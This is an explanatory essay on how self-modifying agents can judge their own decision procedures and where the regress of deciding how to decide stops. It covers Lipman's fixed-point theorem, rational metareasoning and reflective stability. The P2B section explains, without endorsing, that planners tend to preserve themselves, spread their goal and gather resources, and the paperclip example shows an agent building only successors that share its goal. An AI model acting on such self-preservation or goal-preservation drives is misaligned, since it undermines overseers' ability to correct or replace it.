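# How a self-modifying agent should judge its own planning, and where the regress stops

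## Planning, self-modification and the regress of deciding how to decide

The regress of deciding how to decide is a problem in decision theory and philosophy about agents that can choose their own decision methods. Every decision is made by some method. If the agent could have used a different method, it also has to decide which method to use, and that decision needs a method too. The regress rarely matters to most people, because at some point they stop thinking and act. It is more pressing for a self-modifying agent, which can change its own decision procedure, goals or beliefs, because the agent will have to think with whatever it picks.

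### Planners and their successors

A planner is a system that predicts the consequences of possible courses of action and takes one whose predicted consequences it rates highly. The standard account of the rating is expected utility. The planner lists the states the world might be in, gives each state a probability, and gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

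EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all the states *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of a state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state.

Suppes's *The Measurement of Belief* gives the example of a distributor who must decide how many loaves to buy. An order of 700 loaves earns him $21.00 whether or not it rains. An order of 800 earns $19.00 in rain and $24.00 otherwise, and an order of 900 earns $17.00 in rain and $26.50 otherwise. If he thinks rain is as likely as not, and counts a dollar as one unit of utility, the expected utilities are 21.00, 21.50 and 21.75, so he should buy 900. At a 70 per cent chance of rain, the ranking reverses and 700 is best.

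Choosing how many loaves to buy is an object-level choice, a choice about the world. Choosing whether to do this arithmetic or simply repeat last week's order is a meta-level choice, a choice about how to make object-level choices. The distributor can apply the formula to meta-level choices too, by listing his methods as if they were acts and rating each by what it leads to, including the time it takes. Much of the later argument is about whether this solves the problem or only postpones it.

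Self-modification is a meta-level choice with lasting effects. A distributor who tries a rule of thumb on Monday can drop it on Tuesday, because whatever method they used to judge the rule is still available. An agent that overwrites its decision procedure may lose that method, and the new procedure will then judge whether the change was a good one. We can therefore conveniently describe self-modification as the choice of a successor, meaning the agent that acts afterwards. The successor may be the old agent with altered code or a new agent that the old one built.

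### The regress in steps

1. An agent chooses its actions by some method.
2. Other methods are open to it, and they differ in cost and in the quality of the actions they produce, so the agent also faces a choice of method.
3. It can make that choice only by some method.
4. Other methods are open to it there as well, so step 2 applies again, one level up.
5. There is therefore no highest level, and an agent that had to settle each choice of method before relying on it would never act.

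The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern expected utility theory, gave the best-known example of this problem in 1967. A person has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The theory requires her to act on everything that follows logically from what she knows, and the digit follows from the definition of π, so she would have to compute it. Savage thought this wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) uses Savage's passage as an epigraph.

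An example with invented numbers shows where the paradox might come from. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and a try is free. A blind guess has one chance in ten of being right, so it is worth $1. Computing the digit secures the $10, but she thinks the work is equally likely to cost $4 or $20. If she starts computing without knowing which, she pays $12 on average and can expect to lose $2, so guessing is better. She could find out the cost first by reading up on algorithms. Then she would compute if the cost were $4, for a net $6, and guess if it were $20, for $1, which averages $3.50. That is $2.50 more than guessing at once, so if reading up takes $3 worth of her time, she should just guess. But working this out also took time, and it relied on odds and costs that she had to get from somewhere. With a $10 prize, the arithmetic probably wasn't worth doing, but to be confident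 of that she would need to think about it too.

Lipman uses the regress to argue against economists who explain imperfect choices by saying that the agent uses the best decision procedure, given the effort deciding takes. If the agent picks actions imperfectly because doing better takes more effort, it is hard to see why it should pick procedures perfectly. Assuming a perfect choice one level higher raises the same objection at that level. People do stop at some finite level, and the philosopher Hanti Lin asks in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) what would make it rational to do so.

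*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the most explicit statement of what a solution must do. Suppose someone is deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In problem D0, her options are only sums of money. D1 adds the procedures she might use to choose a sum, D2 adds ways of choosing a procedure, and so on. Thorstad requires a solution to identify the problem the agent really faces (such as D0, D1 or some limit of the whole series), show that there is normally a rational thing to do in that problem, and make it plausible that an agent with limited powers faces such a problem at all. The last requirement is hard to meet for problems high in the series, because the effort needed to solve each one rises quickly while the benefit of the extra detail soon shrinks.

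This ladder could be a series of thoughts that the agent has to get through, or a description of the agent's options, whether or not it ever thinks about them. The difference matters a good deal later. A footnote in the preprint of *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* takes the second reading, on which the levels belong to the problem agents face and agents need not represent them. Lipman similarly treats the infinite sequence as something the modeller constructs. Step 5 above concerns only the series of thoughts.

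### Vicious and harmless regresses

An infinite regress is not automatically an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two regresses with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many natural numbers, and few people object to this. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, there are also infinitely many events, but this conflicts with good evidence that past time is finite. Infinitely many events would fit into a finite past only if the gaps between them shrank without limit. Only the second regress is vicious, because of what we know independently about numbers and events.

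The regress of deciding how to decide resembles the infinite series of numbers if its levels are only options open to the agent, but it resembles the infinite series of events if the agent must finish deliberating at every level before acting. An agent that spent half as long on each level as on the one below would finish them all in a finite time, but any physical agent presumably has some shortest step of thought, so it couldn't keep halving the time.

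A regress can go wrong in a second way, which doesn't involve a shortage of time. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Anne has gained a bag, although nobody has lost one. We can explain where each person got the bag, but not why there is a bag in the chain at all. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that such a regress is harmless if we only want to explain each member, and vicious if we want to explain the whole.

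Herbert Simon, the economist who founded the study of bounded rationality, held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. If the deliberation is appropriate only because some further, appropriate deliberation selected it, then each level depends on the next for its justification, and it is unclear what justifies any of them. This problem remains even if the agent never has to carry out the higher levels of deliberation, and it seems more serious than the problem of carrying them out for a theory of how an agent *ought* to plan.

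The usual responses to a regress are to find a foundation, whose standing does not derive from anything else of the same kind, or to let the members of the series support one another. A few philosophers accept the endless series. Logic alone may not settle which response is best. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses are vicious for several different reasons, and that in some cases the verdict depends on weighing a theory's overall advantages and disadvantages, including how parsimonious it is.

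### Fixed points and reflective equilibrium

One hope is that the series stops changing. A fixed point of an operation is something the operation leaves unchanged. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding one turns 10 into 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, approaching 2. Applied to 2, the operation gives 2 again, so 2 is its fixed point. Some operations, such as adding one, have no fixed point. For decision procedures, the operation is to use a procedure to select which procedure to use. A procedure that selects itself is a fixed point, so going up another level changes nothing.

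The related idea of reflective equilibrium comes from Nelson Goodman's work on what justifies the rules of deductive logic. In a passage of *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, he answers that rules and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it licenses an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman grants that this is circular but calls the circle virtuous.

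John Rawls brought the method into moral philosophy, where it is now dominant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts from her considered judgements, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and stands to gain nothing from the answer. She looks for principles that fit and explain these judgements, and revises the principles or the judgements until they agree. In a narrow equilibrium she only makes her existing views coherent. In the wide equilibrium that Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories from other fields, and may end up with very different views. Even her firmest convictions are what Rawls called "provisional fixed points", meaning judgements she holds steady for now, not fixed points in the mathematical sense.

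In planning, the principle might be "maximise expected utility" and the judgement might be that nobody should spend $20 of effort to win $10. The two conflict in Savage's bet. Most people would keep the judgement and amend the principle so that the effort of thinking counts against expected utility. Reaching a wide equilibrium would also mean considering what is known about the difficulty of computations, how well simple rules of thumb have worked, and perhaps an account of the agent's goals.

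Applying Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium to a self-modifying planner raises two difficulties. First, the philosopher Norman Daniels, who developed the method, required that the background theories supporting a principle rest on judgements other than those already supporting it, since otherwise they add no support. A planner that reviews its own record and finds it excellent may fail this requirement if it scored the record by the standards under review. Second, a person revising her moral views mostly leaves alone her capacity to weigh one consideration against another, but a self-modifying planner can revise that capacity too. An equilibrium would therefore have to include the procedure that makes the revisions. It would then also be a fixed point in the mathematical sense, because another round of revision would change nothing.

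### Approving a successor of one's own kind

An agent can endorse its own way of deciding in a weak or a strong sense, and a satisficer shows the difference. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. Thorstad's example is a traveller who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast, and books the first one that qualifies. The simplest satisficer has one threshold and approves any plan whose expected utility exceeds it.

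Suppose the satisficer's threshold is 100 and it is considering which agent should replace it. It expects a successor that is also a satisficer to achieve 105, and a maximiser, an agent that always takes the plan with the highest expected utility, to achieve 140. It approves both, since both exceed 100. The satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it would approve a successor of its own kind. But satisficing is not reflectively stable, a term that Arbital's *Reflective stability* reserves for a property that an agent will insist on in any successor it builds. The entry's example is caring only about paperclips. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will try to build only agents that want the same, since any other successor would make fewer.

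The gap between the two notions widens over a long series of successors. A property tiles if it persists through an indefinite series of successors, each approved by the one before. Satisficing might persist for a thousand generations, but the satisficer's standard still allows the next successor to be a maximiser, which has no evident reason to change back. Stability is also always relative to some property. The paperclip agent keeps its goal but may replace its planning methods every week. Its stability gives people who dislike that goal no reason to think better of the agent.

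### Three questions that are easy to run together

Writers on the regress often conflate three questions: how an agent should evaluate its own planning, whether a planner exists that would endorse itself, and whether the agent could find that planner. An answer to one settles little about the others.

A self-endorsing procedure is easy to find, but it can be a terrible one. For example, an agent that chooses its procedure by the rule "keep whatever procedure is now in force" will keep that rule. Suppose instead that an agent has only two procedures, one cautious and one bold, and that using either to choose a procedure would lead it to pick the other. Neither endorses itself, but the agent still has to use one today, and one may well be better than the other. Even when a self-endorsing choice exists, the agent may be unable to find it. A mathematician can prove that a series of problems reaches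 a fixed point without giving the agent any way to reach it, and if the series is infinitely long, the agent certainly cannot reach it by working through the problems.

The main answers to the regress differ over what stops it. If planning is an act like any other, the agent should judge it at every level by its results, and the regress stops with them. Lipman argues that the series of choices about how to choose reaches a fixed point, a description of the agent's options that already includes every way of thinking further about them. Others would have the agent change itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code. In the tradition of Goodman and Rawls, the agent adjusts its goals, methods and judgements to one another until none of them gives it reason to change the rest. Finally, every agent may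 rely in the end on something it never examines, either an inherited rule or a built-in way of responding, and the regress may stop there whether or not anyone has justified stopping.

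## The view that planning is judged by its results, like any other act

Simon's definition makes the rationality of a choice depend on the deliberation behind it, which then seems to depend on the deliberation behind that. One way to stop this regress is to judge deliberation by its results instead of by the deliberation that led to it. Like any other act, thinking takes time and effort and affects what happens next. The agent's goal already ranks outcomes, so it also ranks ways of thinking by the outcomes they lead to. On this view, the agent can use the same goal to judge its actions, its planning, and its choice of planning methods.

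*The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) applies this view to single inferences. A waiter brings three dishes to a table of three, hears who ordered the first two, and infers who ordered the third. Many other conclusions follow just as validly from what he heard, such as that at least one person at the table ordered something. Icard explains that the waiter draws the useful conclusion because he aims to put each dish in front of the right person. Icard also quotes Alan Turing's 1950 remark that the choice among permitted steps separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, even if neither makes a mistake in logic.

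Thorstad defends a similar idea, which he calls level separation. He asks whether an action is the best one available, whether a way of deliberating is the best one available, and so on for each higher level, and he allows the answers to differ. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad cites evidence that people slow down and feel less sure of themselves when a question contains a trap like this, so they seem to monitor their own thinking fairly well. Checking every quick answer would also waste a lot of effort. He concludes that it may have been rational to let the quick method run, even though it was the wrong method for this puzzle and the resulting belief was irrational. A theory on which the rationality of the monitoring determines the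 rationality of the belief can't allow for this.

If Thorstad is right, the regress of justification goes away, because each level of planning is justified by its results rather than by the level above it. An agent would still need a way to find the best method of deliberating, and this view takes the goal as given.

### Passing the task to a later self

In *Agency*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2021) makes better planning central to his account of what agents are. In one post, he and Ramana Kumar sum up the idea as "Plan to P2B Better", or P2B. The maxim contains its own abbreviation because a planner should plan, among other things, to plan better.

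Kumar and Kokotajlo start from the usual idea of planning, which is predicting consequences and acting on the predictions, but they broaden it in two ways. They count a set of rules of thumb as planning if it gives much the same results with less calculation, and they count carrying out a plan as well as making it. Spelled out, the maxim is to bring about more planners, or better planners, for one's current goal.

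They claim that this covers all the familiar instrumental goals, the aims useful for almost any final goal, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had each listed. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. An agent that stays alive preserves one planner for its goal, and an agent that wins others over to its goal adds more. Data, money and faster methods of calculation all make a planner better. Even glancing up from a phone on the way to a door follows the maxim, because the walker then knows where the handle is and can choose when to reach for it.

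Kumar and Kokotajlo describe this as passing the buck. If a planner can't reach its goal by any obvious action or series of actions, it can leave the task to something else, usually its own future self, after putting that self in a better position. A "better" planner is closer to the goal or can get there faster from where it is. They suggest measuring the distance by something like the number of changes between the current world and one that satisfies the goal. When an obvious action leads straight to the goal, the planner should take it, since an agent that always passed the task on would never finish.

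On this view, choosing a planning method is the same kind of choice as looking up from the phone. Both put a later self in a better position, and the goal determines how much better.

Kumar and Kokotajlo raise the objection that all this is true by definition, and they mostly grant it. They defend the maxim as a useful way to frame questions about agency, and agree that the more detailed lists of instrumental goals are still worth having. But if a better planner is simply one that is better placed to reach the goal, then by definition no agent could serve its goal by becoming a worse planner.

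A reader of the post objected that the best possible agent might be a lookup table, which stores the right action for every situation and calculates nothing. Such a table has no planning to improve, yet it would still tend to stay alive and gather power, so the wish to plan better can't explain those tendencies. Another reader replied that, on the broad definition, anything that acts like a planner is one. The table therefore improves its planning whenever it takes an action that helps it later to reach the goal we would most naturally ascribe to it. This reply keeps the maxim true but makes it even less informative, because "improving one's planning" now covers any act that leaves the agent better placed. A narrower defence applies only to staying alive. The maxim is about having more planners as well as better ones, and when even a perfect table ceases to exist, its goal has one fewer planner.

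A third reader thought one could just as well say that planning serves the acquisition of resources, since better plans let an agent use resources that it couldn't use before. One could reply that agents reach their goals by executing plans, but the objector can say the same of using resources. The reader allowed that this might be a quibble, since something central is going on whatever we call it. By the end of the series, Kokotajlo had moved some way towards the objection. He now thought the key phenomenon was that useful resources such as data, money and influence feed their own growth, and he saw P2B as a step towards understanding it. Which of the two comes first probably matters little for judging planning, because the final goal determines the ranking either way.

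The maxim is also worded as if the agent had only one goal. An agent containing two parts with different goals might become more rational by arranging trades that leave both parts better off, but neither goal alone measures that improvement. The reply was that a planner has a goal by definition, and that such trades either further the goal or fall outside the maxim. This seems a fair reading of the maxim, but it shows how much the view depends on a settled goal. An agent that is still working out what it wants has no ranking of outcomes by which to judge its planning.

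### The value of a computation

The view is harder to dismiss as trivial when it is made quantitative, because a calculation can then show that thinking isn't worthwhile. The quantitative version is called rational metareasoning, where metareasoning means reasoning about one's own reasoning. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces it to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Good wanted to use the idea to control the search for moves in chess. He later used the name "Type II rationality" for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as quoted in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

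Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked the idea into a general theory around 1990. In their definition, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. We can write this as

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[*V*(*b*′)] − *V*(*b*) − E[cost]

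Here *c* is the computation and *b* is what the agent now believes. *V*(*b*) is the expected utility of the act that looks best given those beliefs, and *b*′ is what the agent will believe when it stops thinking. E is an average over what the agent might find. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and take the act that looks best.

Suppose act A yields 10 for certain, act B yields 0 or 16 with equal chance, and computing B's yield in advance reduces the agent's total by 1. B yields 8 on average, so an agent that acts at once takes A and gets 10. An agent that computes first takes B half the time, for 16, and A the other half, for 10, which averages 13. The net value of the computation is therefore 13 − 10 − 1 = 2, and the computation would be worth doing as long as it reduced the total by less than 3.

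The gain comes only from cases in which the agent changes its mind. If B yielded 0 or 9, the agent would choose A whatever it found, so the computation would be worth −1. The formula can therefore identify computations that aren't worth doing.

Icard relies on a theorem that further information, apart from the resources spent getting it, never lowers the expected quality of a choice. The theorem has exceptions, for example in games where the other players know what one has learned. The calculation also requires an agent's present estimate of an act to equal the average of the estimates it expects to have after thinking, just as 8 is the average of 0 and 16. If an agent holds that B is worth 8 but expects some process to leave it believing, on average, that B is worth 12, it should either raise its estimate now or suspect that the process is a kind of brainwashing. This condition matters to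 an agent that can rewrite itself, because a self-modification can supply information but can also change beliefs by other means, or change the goal. The formula covers handing a task to a self that knows more, but applying it to a successor that reasons differently or wants something else requires further argument.

Thinking also differs from other acts in the consequences of trying a bad option. Trying a bad move in a real game may lose the game, whereas simulating one usually takes no more computation than simulating a good move. Hay and colleagues point out that many game-playing programs borrowed their rules for choosing simulations from the theory of repeated gambles, where every trial is real. Those rules examine poor-looking moves too rarely and don't specify when to stop. So we may judge thinking and acting by the same goal, but a good policy for one can be bad for the other.

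### Deciding whether to think

The calculation that gave the answer 2 was itself a piece of thinking. Suppose that it also reduces what the agent gains, and that half the choices the agent meets are like the one above. In the other half, A still yields 10 but B yields 0 or 8, so finding out which can't change the choice and only loses the agent 1. The agent can't tell the two kinds of choice apart without doing the calculation.

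If the agent never finds out about B, it always gets 10. If it always finds out, it gets 12 from choices of the first kind and 9 from the second, which averages 10.5. If it first works out whether finding out is worthwhile, it gets 12 and 10, which averages 11, minus whatever it loses by working that out. If it loses 0.25, this third habit yields 10.75 and is the best of the three. If it loses 0.75, the third habit yields 10.25, and the agent would do better to find out every time.

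The regress returns here. To choose among these habits, the agent has to compare 10, 10.5 and 10.75, and the comparison takes effort too. At most it lifts the agent from 10.5 to 10.75, so if the effort takes away more than 0.25, the agent should have skipped the comparison and always found out. Establishing that would take yet another calculation.

Replying to Savage in the same journal issue, the philosopher Ian Hacking said that we can count the effort of as many levels of thinking as we like, provided we disregard the effort of the last one. A scientist might spend ten minutes deciding whether to run an exact calculation or a rough simulation, when either will occupy a computer for hours. The ten minutes are negligible by comparison. Icard agrees about the scientist but asks how we know that the effort is negligible in general. In the example above, the most that an agent could gain fell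 from 3 for finding out about B to 0.5 for deciding whether to find out, and then to 0.25 for comparing the habits. Nothing guarantees that the effort of thinking will fall as quickly.

Hay and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how much thinking can be worthwhile. If each computation lowers the agent's utility by the same amount, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the gain from perfect information divided by that amount. In the first example this is 3 ÷ 1 = 3. They also show that the limit applies only to the average. Suppose an agent is choosing between an act that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is either one-third or two-thirds, and each simulation of the second act lowers its utility only slightly. It should keep simulating while the successes and failures are nearly equal, and they may stay that way for any length of time. The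 best policy is certain to stop eventually, but on an unlucky run its simulations can use up more utility than the decision is worth.

This theorem includes a penalty for running simulations but none for choosing which ones to run. It shows that a best policy for thinking exists and that the policy eventually stops, but not how much effort it takes to find that policy.

Icard puts the remaining difficulty as three claims that can't all be true: we can always consult the theory about what to do, consulting it is deliberation, and under the theory we sometimes shouldn't deliberate at all. He gives up the first claim. We can still use the theory to help design an agent and to assess afterwards what an agent did, but we can't require an agent to consult it before every choice.

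In Icard's computer simulation, an agent that adjusted how much it sampled to suit each problem did slightly better than agents that always sampled the same amount. Icard generated random decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 100. Seven simulated agents each drew a fixed number of samples, between one and nine, from a model of the situation before choosing. Each sample lowered the agent's score by an amount that depended on the problem. An eighth agent used a simple table to choose its number of samples based on that deduction, from 15 when it was very small to 1 when it was very large. Over 100,000 runs, the best of the fixed agents averaged 67.4. The eighth averaged 68.5, although Icard deducted the equivalent of an extra sample each time it consulted its table. Without that extra deduction, it averaged 70.6.

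So deciding how long to think can be worthwhile, even after counting the effort of deciding. But Icard wrote the table. The experiment would have tested the regress more severely if the agent had chosen the table from among possible ones and the effort of that search had counted against its results.

### Looking one step ahead

The usual way to limit the computation used in metareasoning is the myopic estimate, in which the agent values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. It compares the best act now with the best act after one more computation. In the example with A and B, one computation is enough to determine the best act, so the myopic estimate is exactly right.

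Myopic evaluation goes wrong when no single computation can change the agent's choice but several together could. Suppose option A yields 10 units of utility, while option B yields 18 if two independent conditions both hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and checking either one uses up 1 unit. B's expected value is initially 4.5. If the agent checks one condition and it holds, that value rises to 9, so the agent would take A whatever the first check showed. The myopic value of checking is therefore −1, and the agent takes A without checking, for a utility of 10.

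The better plan is to check one condition, and check the other only if the first holds. Half the time the first fails, and the agent takes A and is left with 9. The other half of the time it runs both checks and gets either 18 or 10, which averages 12 after deducting the checks. The plan is worth 10.5 on average.

Hay and colleagues show that whenever the myopic estimate favours another computation, the best policy would also continue, so the myopic agent may stop too early but never too late. They also show that stopping is safe if the myopic agent would stop now and in every situation that further thinking could lead to. The example does not meet this condition, because after one favourable check the myopic agent would run the second.

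They propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, for cases where each computation bears on at most one act. It considers any number of further computations, as long as they all bear on the same act. Both checks above concern B, so a blinkered agent would find the better plan. In tests with 25 possible acts, the blinkered policy clearly did best of the policies they compared. The myopic policy stopped improving once no single simulation could change its choice.

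Cruder estimates can work well too. In small-board Go, a program that chose its first-step simulations by estimating their value won up to 64 per cent of its games against a standard rival. Hay and colleagues had first played calibration games to find a good threshold for stopping, so here too people did the higher-level reasoning about when the program should stop.

### What the best choice of thoughts would cost

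*Learning to Select Computations* (2018), the conference version of the 2017 paper, describes selecting computations optimally, without approximations, as computationally intractable. It proposes a method that learns a policy from experience. The method builds on the observation that the true value of the information lies between the myopic value and the value of knowing everything. In the example with two conditions, these limits are 0 and 2 before any penalty for computing, and both are fairly easy to calculate.

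Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an act with a known chance of success and one the agent initially knows nothing about. If success is worth 1 and each simulation deducts 0.01, the best policy runs at most 22 simulations. If each deducts 0.001, the limit is 247. Even in this very simple case, the work of computing the policy grows with the inverse square of the deduction, so it increases about a hundredfold while the limit on simulations increases only about elevenfold. They think computing the policy is justified when the deduction per simulation is large or the decision is critical.

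Russell and Subramanian hold that full rationality about one's own thinking is seldom useful, because choosing which computations to run is often harder than solving the original problem. They propose rating whole programs instead. An agent is "bounded-optimal" if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. Such a program may contain crude rules for when to stop thinking, and the agent never has to justify how much it thought about a particular decision. Results are still the only standard, but the designer applies it to the whole program before the agent starts running.

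A self-modifying agent must use its current program to search for a better one, and the search takes time that it could have spent acting. It also needs to know when to stop searching, and in practice it will probably rely on a stopping rule that it hasn't examined.

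## The view that the regress converges to a fixed point

An agent must at some point stop searching for a better method, and stopping would be easier to justify if the higher levels of the regress eventually added nothing. Lipman proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, the agent's options do stop growing. We can conclude much less from the theorem about whether the agent will choose well among them.

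### A sure $100 or a hard calculation

Lipman's example resembles Savage's bet on a digit of π. An agent can take $100 or an amount called *f*(1). The agent knows that *f*(1) is defined as $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. A perfect reasoner would see at once which amount is larger, but a limited reasoner doesn't know the value of *f*(1), so from its point of view the value might as well be random.

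Lipman models this ignorance as uncertainty about the state of the world. He allows states that are logically impossible, and he models thinking as ruling them out. If the number is prime, it couldn't have been otherwise, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation may still think there is a 60 per cent chance that it isn't prime. That agent would value *f*(1) at $120 and prefer it to the $100. Finding out first would raise the expected payoff to $160, because the agent would take the $100 if the number were prime.

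The agent therefore has more options than the two original actions. It could also use a calculator or look for an approximation, though it may not know how long these would take or whether the calculator can handle 500 digits. It might settle those doubts by buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language, but it may have doubts about these options too.

Lipman describes the process with two operations. *U* takes a set of options and gives the agent's uncertainty about them. *D* takes that uncertainty and gives the procedures open to the agent, where a procedure is either an immediate action or a computation whose result determines the next step. Applying *U* and then *D* to the original actions gives a larger set of options, and we can apply them to that set in turn. The regress stops if it reaches a set *O* such that

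*O* = *D*(*U*(*O*))

This fixed point is a set of options that already includes every way of thinking about those options. Such a set is easy to find if the agent has no uncertainty, or no way to reduce it, because the original actions are then the whole set. Lipman wants a fixed point that requires neither assumption.

### Why the finite levels may not be enough

Let *D*0 be the original actions, *D*1 the set after one round of additions, *D*2 the set after two, and so on. The obvious candidate for a fixed point is the union of these sets. It passes half the test, because every option in it entered at some finite level and the model already describes the agent's uncertainty about that option.

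But the combined set can leave out some options. For example, a procedure might investigate a doubt from level 0, then one from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. It uses computations from every level, so it does not belong to *D*1, *D*2 or any later set in the series. Lipman explains that an agent at any finite level can ask only about the levels below it, so it can never think about the series as a whole.

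Lipman also has a procedure that takes only two steps, which avoids the objection that a procedure that never ends is not a real option. The first computation can have infinitely many results, and each result sends the agent to a doubt at a different level. For instance, an agent might ask an adviser which level is worth worrying about and then investigate the level the adviser names. But the plan has to provide for every answer the adviser could give, so it too is missing from every finite level.

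The finite levels are enough under three restrictions. Each computation must have a finite number of possible results, each must draw on no more than a fixed, finite number of levels, and each procedure must have a maximum number of steps. A procedure can then contain only finitely many computations, so it appears in the list just above the highest level they come from. Lipman accepts a limit on steps when the agent has a deadline and every computation takes some minimum time. Otherwise he finds it artificial, because there is usually time for one more computation.

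A machine with finite memory and a deadline seems to satisfy all three restrictions, so Lipman's longer series may be unnecessary for any agent that could be built. Even so, the fixed point combines all the finite levels, and no single level needs to contain all of it.

### Going past the finite levels

Without those restrictions, Lipman continues the series beyond the finite levels. He starts with the combined set, adds the procedures that become available only once all the finite levels have been combined, adds the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, and continues in the same way. Mathematicians number the positions in such a series with the ordinals, which begin 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. An ordinal such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, is called a limit ordinal. At each limit ordinal,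 Lipman combines everything from the earlier levels.

The series stops growing at a limit if no procedure can draw on levels all the way up to it. Whether a procedure can do this depends on the limit's cofinality, which is the length of the shortest increasing sequence that eventually passes every position below the limit. The sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on passes every position below ω, so a procedure can reach ω with countably many computations, or no more than there are whole numbers. The first uncountable ordinal is the smallest limit that no countable sequence can reach, because for any countable list of positions below it, another position lies above everything on the list but still below the limit.

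Suppose, for example, that each of the agent's computations produces a finite string of letters and draws on finitely many levels. A history is the record of what the agent has computed so far, with the results. A procedure can then generate at most countably many histories, so it uses at most countably many computations. These all come from below some position that is itself below the first uncountable ordinal. The procedure is therefore already on the list when the series reaches that ordinal, and nothing remains to add.

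Lipman's first theorem generalises this argument. The series has reached a fixed point at a limit ordinal α if

cf(α) > max(ξ, #*H*)

for every procedure available at α. Here cf(α) is the cofinality of α, #*H* is the number of histories that the procedure can generate, and ξ is a cap on how many levels a single computation can draw on. His second theorem shows that #*H* is at most the sum of (#*L*)ⁿ over all finite *n*, where #*L* is the number of different outputs a computation can have. Set theory provides a limit ordinal whose cofinality exceeds any given size, so a high enough α always exists.

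This "always" depends on the cap ξ. If the agent could run any computation, then for every set of states it could run one that determines whether the true state is in that set. A set has more subsets than members, even when it is infinite, so there would always be more procedures than states. Lipman shows that no fixed point would then exist, because there would be too few states to represent the agent's uncertainty about all the procedures. He considers the cap a mild restriction, since ξ can be a very large infinite number. His only other substantial requirement is that adding new options leaves the agent's view of the old ones unchanged.

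### What the fixed point leaves out

The series is the modeller's device, so Lipman's agent never works through it. The agent chooses the option on the completed list that it perceives as best. The theorem holds even if that perception is badly wrong. Suppose the agent is certain that every number ending in 7 is prime, and sees that its 500-digit number ends in 7. It takes the $100 without calculating, even though *f*(1) may well be $200, and in Lipman's sense it has chosen the optimal procedure. Lipman cites Karl Popper's observation that we explain even the behaviour of lunatics by supposing that they do what seems best to them.

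This is enough to show, as Lipman intends, that economists can assume without contradiction that a limited agent uses the "optimal" decision procedure. A planner would need much more than this to know that its methods are good.

The proof also doesn't show how to construct the fixed point or work out how a situation will look to the agent. Lipman calls the origin of these perceptions an important and difficult problem, and he expects them to depend on how the agent encounters the facts. For example, a player with 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is clearly better than the first, but may well miss the better strategy if it is in row 20,000.

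Some of the uncertainty also remains at the fixed point, where no procedure can settle every doubt about itself. The theorem does not guarantee that the list has a best member, either. An agent might have an endless series of procedures, each more thorough than the last and each slightly better in the agent's judgment. Thorstad's requirement that there is normally a rational thing to do would then need a separate argument.

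Finally, Lipman's agent chooses from the completed list without further computation. It relies on what he calls its "gut-level" view, which it has before it computes anything. If the agent had to think about which member of the list was best, that thinking would be another procedure, which should already have been on the list.

### A firm that keeps changing its rules

Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) reaches a less favourable conclusion. Mongin had studied the regress with Bernard Walliser in the 1980s, and Lipman remarked in a footnote that their approach and conclusions were quite different from his own. Mongin also regards a regress as harmless if it converges, but he uses "converges" differently, to mean that the recommended decision stays the same from some level onwards.

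He illustrates the problem with a firm whose most profitable output depends on the wage rate. Say it should make 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. At the first level, the best rule is "make 100 if the wage is low and 60 if it is high". But the firm pays programmers to work out its output, and their pay also depends on the wage. At the second level, the firm takes this into account and looks for the rule *r* that maximises

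*U*(*e*, *r*(*e*)) − *C*(*e*, *r*)

where *e* is the wage, *U* is the profit before paying the programmers, and *C* is the cost of using the rule.

Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it distinguishes more cases. At a low wage, "always make 100" gives the same output as the original rule and costs less, and the same is true of "always make 60" at a high wage. The firm should therefore drop its original rule, which leaves it relying on a second-level rule that selects "always make 100" at a low wage and "always make 60" at a high one. That rule also distinguishes two cases, so at the third level the firm should replace it with a cheaper one. The same thing happens at every later level, so the regress never converges unless the best output is the same at every wage.

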